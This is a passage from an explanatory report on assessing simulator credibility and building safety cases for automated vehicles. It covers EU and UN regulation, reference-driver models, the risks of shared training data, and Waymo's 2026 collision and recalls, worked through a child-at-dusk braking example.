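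During **verification**, the team checks that the software correctly carries out the intended calculations, before comparing the simulator with reality. It looks for programming errors, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and searches for combinations of settings that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also changes the settings slightly to see which ones matter most. If 10% more rain delays detection by 0.05 s and a 10% darker coat delays it by 0.01 s, the team should calibrate the rain more carefully than the coat's darkness.

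Under the regulation, a team can compare simulated and real results for the sensor models alone, the sensors together with the simulated environment, the vehicle's motion, or everything at once. The regulation names camera, lidar and radar models, so the assessment extends to synthetic sensor data. Suggested measures include the detection rate, positions and speeds over time, and when braking starts. These are more useful for safety than an image score such as FID.

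The regulation sets no minimum score. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds and has to justify them, so two companies could submit simulators of very different quality. The validation may be done at only one of the levels, so it can miss errors that appear only when the parts run together. The authority must review the documents but can choose whether to carry out physical tests of the complete tool.

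The team must also choose enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator performs the same way outside them, which is very hard. For example, a simulator validated only in thinner fog might not reproduce the sudden drop in detection seen in the French fog chamber. The regulation gives no method for showing that a simulator can be trusted beyond the tested range, and most of the cases that nobody can stage fall outside that range.

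**Uncertainty.** The team estimates the uncertainty in its input data, in the model's settings and in the design of the model itself, and then works out how much the final result could change. Suppose the simulated car brakes fully 0.45 s after the child steps out. It has 0.57 s, so it stops with 0.12 s to spare. Errors in the rain could shift the braking time by 0.08 s, errors in the rendering by 0.06 s and errors in the brake model by 0.05 s. If these are independent, the combined uncertainty is

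√(0.08² + 0.06² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11 s,

and the car still just stops in time. If all three errors delay braking together, they add up to 0.19 s, and the car hits the child at about 14 km/h. The regulation requires safety margins that suit the uncertainty but gives no formula for them. A manufacturer could therefore report a pass on one reasonable assumption and a collision on another.

The team collects all this in a "simulation handbook", which it maintains for as long as it uses the simulator. The approval process also includes physical tests. On a track, for example, the car has to avoid a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, including when other objects such as a ball or a shopping bag are present.

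The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking and left the credibility assessment unchanged. The manufacturer must declare the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the authority tests the system with an object of that size at places such as the far side of a bend or the bottom of a ramp. The amendment was also a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars with automated parking. Other fully automated vehicles could still get EU approval only under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

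### Does the assessment work for a world model?

The EU regulation defines a model as any representation of a system or process, a definition broad enough to include a world model. Some of its requirements would be easy to meet. A team can store the exact version of the generator and the random noise used to generate each video, and it can measure how the detector's results vary across ten generated children.

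Other requirements assume that engineers wrote the simulator's equations. For lidar in fog, a team can compare the simulator's output with the formula for how fog weakens the beam. There is no formula for how a generated child should look, so the team can check the generator's code but not whether the child it generates looks right.

The requirements on model parameters suit neural image generators even less well. The regulation defines a model parameter as a value that developers can't observe directly and have to infer from real data, a definition that also covers the weights of a neural network. It then requires a distribution or confidence interval for critical parameters that the data don't fully determine. A large generator has billions of weights, and no one can say what most of them do individually. An authority would probably have to accept uncertainty estimates for the generated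 images instead.

Two provisions could be more useful. Manufacturers have to explain why they trust the quality of inputs from other companies, which would cover a generator that a supplier trained on online videos. They also have to estimate the uncertainty from the model's design, if possible by comparing different approaches. To do this, a team could run the child example in both a physics-based simulator and a world model, then investigate every case where the car stops in only one.

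The rules do not exclude learned generators, but they give no method for assessing them. Oefinger and colleagues find the same gap in ISO 21448, the scenario-based standards and the established methods for assessing simulator credibility, all of which assume that engineers can check the simulator against independent measurements. They note that a recent publication from a standards body mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their results. Oefinger and colleagues' admissibility ladder is a proposal that no authority has to use.

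### What the UN regulation adds

The UN rules put less weight on fixed tests than traditional vehicle regulation does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining at a session in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass marks. This is sensible for a system that faces endless combinations of conditions, because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass any fixed list of tests. But approval then depends heavily on how well the authority can judge the manufacturer's evidence.

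According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global version, that evidence has to come from virtual tests, track tests and driving on real roads. In the child example, a manufacturer might simulate the child at dusk in rain, test the braking with a dummy on a dry track, and record ordinary pedestrians on rainy evenings to check the detector. No method covers the whole situation, so the manufacturer has to argue that the results fit together.

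WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, and that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft of these rules was based on earlier UN work: a 2022 framework document and a set of guidelines on requirements and test methods.

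An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, a camera simulator might not produce raindrops on the lens. The requirement would help an assessor only if the manufacturer knows about the limitation, which is least likely when the simulator is a learned generator.

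Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the claims in the safety case. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs) that would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can do. This could let an assessor check hundreds of dangerous cases that no track could stage. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator and the simulated rain is too thin, the confirming test will repeat the manufacturer's mistake. A physical test, or at least a simulator from another source, would be a much better check.

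Much of the practical detail will come from a guidance document for the two UN texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft covers the credibility of simulations but creates no new obligations, and the responsible working party discussed a revised version in September 2026. The same forum expects a separate reference document on artificial intelligence in June 2027. It's too early to say whether that document will cover AI in the simulator as well as AI in the car.

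### The United States, Britain and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority routinely examines a simulator before a car goes on sale. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation and on how the American position might affect future domestic rules. Because the United States voted for the regulation, it has to consider it under its own rule-making process but doesn't have to adopt it. Until it adopts the regulation, American developers can choose whether to follow the UN credibility criteria.

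Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement, so UN Regulation No. 185 could apply there directly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets up a national authorisation scheme, which the government plans to bring fully into operation in the second half of 2027. The Act requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the details of testing to later rules.

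Britain and the European Commission have proposed letting manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones in UN vehicle rules more generally. GlobalAutoRegs lists the questions still open after a workshop on the proposal, including the qualifications of authorities and test laboratories, the levels of credibility, and how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. The EU regulation also leaves most of these points to judgement. Agreement on a method for setting margins would be especially valuable, because the choice of margin can turn a collision into a pass, as in the braking example.

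China is preparing its own mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says it will build on the global regulation with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), drafting was complete by late June, and the standard introduces standardised test scenarios within the same combination of virtual, track and road tests. Standardised scenarios make cars easier to compare, but manufacturers can also tune their systems to them. Neither account mentions synthetic sensor data or learned generators.

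### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's rules influence what manufacturers test because a poor rating can hurt sales, even though it doesn't keep a car off the market. Since 2024 the programme has used computer simulations of occupants in side impacts, which manufacturers validate against physical tests. The simulations show how a body moves in a crash and involve no cameras or lidar.

Simulation has a smaller role in crash avoidance tests, where manufacturers can use it for the head-on cases. A simulation of two approaching cars might include realistic camera images, or it might give the planner the other car's position directly. The second kind does not test whether the detector would have found the other car.

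## Building a safety argument on synthetic results

Under EU and UN rules, a manufacturer is expected to present a safety case, which explains why its virtual, track and road tests together show that a car is safe enough. The case can include a million passed simulations, but the manufacturer still has to give reasons to think the results apply to a real child on a real street.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

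A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in one city. The developer splits it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough for test results or documents to support directly. Many developers draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, the reasoning between them, and context. The context covers where a claim applies and what the developer assumes, such as that the brakes are in good condition.

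The context attached to a safety claim can narrow it considerably. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) includes an example safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context limits this to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and road users that behave randomly. The evidence can therefore support a claim about driving in CARLA, but a claim about real streets would need a further argument that CARLA is similar enough to them.

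*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. For example, "The detector finds the child in 0.3 s, so the car stops" is part of the risk argument, while the confidence argument covers whether the simulated rain is realistic enough for us to believe the 0.3 s. The confidence argument is usually harder to make with synthetic data.

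A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the safety case. If the car hits a dummy on a track in conditions where the developer claimed it would always stop, the claim is false. If an engineer discovers that a bug halved the simulated rain, the claim may still be true, but the rain tests no longer support it. A developer has to look for both kinds of defeater, and if a safety case lists none, the developer probably didn't look for any.

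UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable but doesn't prescribe how to construct one. In their 2026 paper on the life cycle of safety arguments, Loba and colleagues cite the view that UL 4600 encourages developers to build the product around the safety case, while ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in car electronics, can give the impression that the case is something to finish just before release. A team that writes its argument last tends to build it around whatever results it already has, and Loba and colleagues cite aviation as a field where this bias has led to severe incidents. This mistake is easy to make with a simulator, because runs in dry daylight take the least effort to collect.

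Developers publish only parts of their safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published a tree of claims that extends to the company's safety culture, but Loba and colleagues note that it is meant for outside readers and contains no evidence for the claims. Waymo has published methods for one part of such a tree, including a dozen papers on how to judge a car's behaviour against a human driver's. An outsider can learn something from both, but probably couldn't use either to trace a claim about a child at dusk down to the test results.

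### Writing the claim for the child

The claim "The car detects a child in time at dusk in rain" is too vague to test because "in time" depends on the speed, the distance and the road surface. At 50 km/h, with the car braking at 6 m/s² on a wet road, the 0.28 s available is too short. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, that leaves 0.08 s for the perception component and the planner to share, which is less than two frames at 20 frames a second.

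The developer would have to restrict the car before running a single test, for example to 40 km/h past parked vehicles at dusk in rain. At that speed it needs about 10.3 m to stop and covers the other 9.7 m in 0.87 s. Subtracting 0.2 s for the brakes and an assumed 0.1 s for the planner leaves a little under 0.6 s for detection. A limit of 0.5 s keeps a small margin, and the claim becomes:

> When a child steps out from behind a parked vehicle at least 20 m ahead, the perception component reports the child to the planner within 0.5 s in at least 99% of encounters. This claim applies at dusk, at speeds of up to 40 km/h and in rain of up to 20 mm/h.

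The team also has to define when timing starts, perhaps when a tenth of the child's outline is visible. The 99% figure has to come from higher in the safety argument's tree, where the developer decides how much risk to accept from this hazard.

### Five supports and how each could fail

The claim needs five supports. The evidence and defeaters below are examples.

| Support | Evidence | What would defeat it |
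|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the cases that matter | A list of conditions that disturb the sensors, their estimated share of real encounters, and the number of valid tests of each combination | Fleet recordings of children with umbrellas, when no test contained one |
| The ground truth is correct | A check by people of randomly chosen frames, including frames that a filter rejected | Labels that begin three frames after the child comes into view |
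| The synthetic data are faithful enough | Detection delays for real children, recorded from a parked car, compared with delays in synthetic versions of the same scenes | Detection that takes much longer in real rain than in simulated rain |
| Paired tests agree | Track runs with a dummy, the same software and logged timing | A dummy detected late on the track but in time in the simulator |
| The pass criterion is right | Measured braking on a wet road, and measured planner and brake delays | Brakes that take 0.4 s to respond when cold and wet |

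**Coverage** is the hardest support to complete, because a list of conditions contains only what somebody thought of. The team can check it by sampling real recordings at random and seeing whether each falls into a class it tested. If all of 300 recordings do, at most about 1% of such scenes lie outside the list, at 95% confidence. Children rarely run out in front of cars, so the team would have to sample recordings of a substitute, such as children standing at the kerb at dusk in rain.

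Ground truth errors can make the car look better or worse than it is. If the labels begin three frames late, every detection looks 0.15 s faster than it was, and nobody has a reason to question the result.

To account for imperfect fidelity, the team can subtract the measured error from the time limit. If detection takes up to 0.08 s longer in real rain than in simulated rain, a 0.5 s limit should become 0.42 s in synthetic tests. This margin covers only the kinds of rain the team has recorded.

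The failure rate bound from the **paired tests** has to fit within the 1% of failures that the claim allows. By the method in the section on risk estimation, 300 pairs without false confidence give a bound of 1%, which leaves no room for failures in the simulator. With 600 such pairs the bound is 0.5%, which leaves 0.5% for the simulator. Both bounds apply to a dummy, so the team still needs the recordings from the parked car to connect them to real children.

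All five supports have to hold. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23% if they are independent and could be as high as 25% otherwise. Loba and colleagues mention subjective logic, a method for carrying such uncertainties through a tree of claims, although the 5% figures would still be somebody's judgement.

### What counts as a pass?

A test that checks only whether the car hits the child can pass a car that avoided the collision for the wrong reason. *OnCue* (2026) describes tests in which a road user emerges from a hidden position and the car has between 0.5 and 3 s to respond. The researchers varied only the response time in 291 situations with pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles, which gave 882 tests.

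One driving system avoided the cyclist in 29 situations when it had 1 s to respond but hit the cyclist when it had 3 s, although more time should have made the test easier. In those 1 s tests, the car was typically about 1 s ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared, so it may have passed before the cyclist reached its path. In the 104 situations where it collided both times, it was typically only 0.15 s ahead. *OnCue* therefore reports collisions together with whether the car braked and whether its response was safe. A time limit on detection, like the 0.5 s above, also avoids this problem.

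Neither criterion is fair when nobody could have stopped in time. If the child appears 8 m ahead, the car will hit the child at 40 km/h even with perfect detection, so the tester needs another way to tell a good response from a bad one.

Waymo compares the car with a simulated human. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how a careful and competent person would respond to the same conflict. Its predecessor, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), mainly models when that driver would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and keeps adjusting the response as the situation develops.

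*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast its apparent size grows, rather than receiving exact positions. This makes distant vehicles harder to judge. The simulated driver then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules until the vehicle breaks one.

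At each step the model calculates how badly its current plan fits what is likely to happen, which the researchers treat as surprise, and adds this to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the model makes a new plan. If the threshold is 1, a mild conflict that adds 0.05 every tenth of a second produces a reaction after 2 s, and a severe one that adds 0.25 produces one after 0.4 s. The model evaluates only a limited number of new plans, as a person under pressure would, and moving the foot between the pedals adds another 0.2 s.

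The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking vehicle ahead and an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the lane. With the same settings, they then tested it on a third, in which a vehicle fails to give way at a junction. This is a reasonable test of whether the model generalises, but all three conflicts involve vehicles, and a child is much narrower than a car and can turn round in one step. The researchers programmed the expected traffic rules separately for each situation, so someone would have to decide what the simulated driver expects of a child beside a parked van. A driver who expects the child to stay on the pavement will react later, which sets an easier standard for the car.

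Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, so the company helped develop the standard it uses to evaluate itself. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, which at least lets other researchers test these choices.

### A real child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in circumstances very similar to the running example. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV; the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo told EVMagz that the child stood up straight away and walked to the pavement.

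The car did well compared with the model, but it still hit a child, and the comparison apparently takes the approach speed as given. At 6 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs less than half a metre to stop. If the car had been going only about 1 mph slower when the child appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped in time.

A careful driver might have been going slower. NHTSA notes that the collision happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers how the system is designed to behave around school zones. Waymo says ReD can model a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict entirely. That would be a better comparison for this collision than one that begins when the child appears.

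Waymo's researchers have also used NIEON on reconstructed fatal crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 16 simulated conflicts, the Waymo system removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%. The Waymo system left less than half as much risk as NIEON, although 16 conflicts is a small sample.

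For the child claim, doing better than a human driver model shouldn't be enough where stopping is possible. Suppose the model starts full braking after 1.2 s and the car after 1.0 s. At 40 km/h on a wet road, with a child 20 m ahead, the model hits the child at 24 km/h and the car at 15 km/h. The car does better, but a system that met the claim would have stopped. A sensible rule would require the car to stop whenever physically possible and compare it with the model only in the remaining cases.

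### When generator and detector learned from the same recordings

A developer may train its detector and its scene generator on the same fleet recordings. If these contain few children with umbrellas, the detector may be bad at finding them and the generator may be bad at generating realistic images of them. The synthetic tests would then be least reliable for the cases the detector handles worst.

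Suppose that 10% of children in real rain carry umbrellas, and that the detector misses 30% of those children and 1% of the others. Its real miss rate is 3.9%. If the generator draws umbrellas in only 1% of its scenes, the measured miss rate is about 1.3%. An engineer who notices the shortage can ask for more umbrellas. But if the generator copies the few umbrellas in the recordings, which the detector has also learned, the detector might miss only 5% of the generated children with umbrellas. The measured rate would then be 1.4%, even with umbrellas in 10% of the scenes.

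Labels can cause the same problem. If the labelling software missed children in black coats in the recordings, the detector learned to treat them as background. The generator, trained on the same labels, learned that boxes marked "pedestrian" rarely contain black coats, so a request for a child at dusk may produce mostly children in brighter clothes.

No one seems to have measured this effect directly. The closest evidence is that the driving system VAD performed poorly in HUGSIM scenes from datasets it hadn't been trained on, but this is suggestive at best because the rendering quality may also have differed.

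The most useful remedy is to withhold some recordings from both the generator and the detector, preferably ones from other cities, seasons and sensors. The team can then compare the detector's miss rate on those recordings with its miss rate on synthetic versions of them. A physics-based simulator is another check, because its umbrellas come from an artist or a scanner and its rain comes from equations. People who didn't build the generator should also choose some of the cases.

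Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI critic that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Without one, Waymo says, the driving system risks "grading its own homework." A separate critic should help catch bad decisions, but it will help less when the driving system fails to detect a child if both learned from the same recordings and labels, because the critic may miss the same child.

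**Reused tests** are also a poor basis for estimating a detector's miss rate. Suppose a detector misses a child in each of 100 synthetic dusk scenes, and the team adds those scenes to the training data. If the new version passes all 100, it may have learned to find children at dusk in general, or only in those scenes. The team should keep the scenes to check that the old failure doesn't return, but it needs new ones to estimate the miss rate. Changing the random noise in the generator isn't enough if the street, the van and the child's path stay the same.

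A test set can become unreliable through repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 500 scenes, and every version really misses 5% of children. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will appear to miss only about 3.2%, by luck. The team would learn only which version suited those scenes. To avoid this, a separate group can keep a final set of scenes, test the chosen version on it once, and replace the set after a few releases.

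### Finding a fault and proving safety

Developers use synthetic results in two ways, which need very different amounts of supporting evidence. One is to find faults. If the simulated car hits a child, and does so again when an engineer reruns the scene, the engineer can check that the child actually appears in the frames and test the system on similar real recordings. If the fault is real, it is worth fixing even if the scene is unusual and nobody knows how often it happens.

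A team that offers a pass as proof of safety is making a claim about all the encounters it didn't run. That claim needs every support in the table, and the frames usually contain nothing odd for an engineer to investigate.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that their detector has a serious problem with umbrellas. If it does, the simulator has a 60% chance of revealing it, because the synthetic umbrellas may be too similar to the training data. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. After a failure, the chance of a real problem is

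(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

After a pass, it is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%.

If the system fails the synthetic test, it is worth spending an afternoon checking real recordings, which should show whether the problem is real. If it passes, there is still a one in ten chance of a serious problem, which is far too high to release a car. Repeating the test a million times would hardly help, because any error in the synthetic umbrellas would be present in every run.

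Waymo argues that no company can find every edge case on the road, and that closed-loop simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. This is a good argument for using simulation to look for faults. Waymo also doesn't rely on simulation alone. In June, it reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

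Waymo did this analysis itself, but the differences are large and based on real crashes. A developer with such a record has much better grounds for trusting its whole process, including simulation, than one that has only run simulations. Still, the record is an average over several years of software versions and mostly ordinary driving. It would contain too few encounters with a child at dusk in rain, at the frequency assumed earlier, to rule out even a 10% failure rate in that situation.

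### Floods and construction zones

Waymo's 2026 recalls show how a car with a good average record can still handle particular situations badly. The company described the problems in two filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones.

| | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
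| Filed | 6 May | 17 June, updated 2 July |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Defect | On faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross | The car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed |
| Remedy | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive, using weather controls and changes to the maps; the final remedy was still in development | A software update on all driverless vehicles by 29 June, plus operational changes |

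The flood recall followed an event on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. A claim that the perception component detects floodwater would have been true here, but the car would still have been unsafe. Waymo temporarily restricted its service the same day, but the limits were evidently not enough. About two weeks after filing the recall, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

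The construction recall involved at least 13 cars or incidents. Cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Only the first possible cause is a perception failure. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

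Floods and roadworks are ordinary hazards that any developer could have listed, and Waymo's examples of generated scenes in February included a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo may have failed to test these situations, tested them in an unrealistic simulator, or seen the problem and misjudged it. These would be different faults in a safety case, and the recalls don't show which one occurred because neither filing mentions simulation.

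### Changing the argument after a failure

Loba and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should keep monitoring and updating a safety argument after the cars are on the road. For example, if a real car takes 0.9 s to detect a child with an umbrella, the developer should first stop relying on the child claim and restrict the car, such as by lowering its speed in rain. The developer can then reconstruct the scene and run the old software on it in the simulator.

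If the simulated detector is also late, the simulator could have revealed the fault, but the team never ran that case. Coverage was inadequate, and the team should look for other omissions. If the simulated detector finds the child in 0.3 s, the problem is worse, because the simulator is too easy. That casts doubt on every earlier pass with an umbrella and perhaps on every pass in rain. If the real detector had been fast enough and the car had still driven on, as in the flood, the detection claim would still hold. The gap would be higher in the tree, where the developer assumed that the car would act on what it detected.

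A safety argument also needs evidence that the remedy works. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one again concerns closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports 11 closed-lane events between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision. Three happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had restricted its cars to prevent such events. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo attributes the new recall to unusual circumstances, so the cause may differ from the one in June, but the June update did not keep the cars out of closed lanes.

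Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus could start moving again too early. Most of the reported violations came after the update, so NHTSA is now examining whether it worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

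A developer can calculate in advance how many miles of driving would confirm a fix. If a fault appeared about once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without a recurrence would show, at 95% confidence, that it is no more common than before. Showing that it is ten times rarer would take 15 million such miles. Until then, the developer should describe the fix as promising in the safety case and keep some of the restrictions in place.

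A failure can also cast doubt on claims about quite different situations. The other November recall followed a collision in May, in which a car correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal but set off without permission when passing vehicles hid the officer from view, and hit another vehicle. A team working on the child example should test whether its car would also lose track of a child who steps back behind the van for a second.
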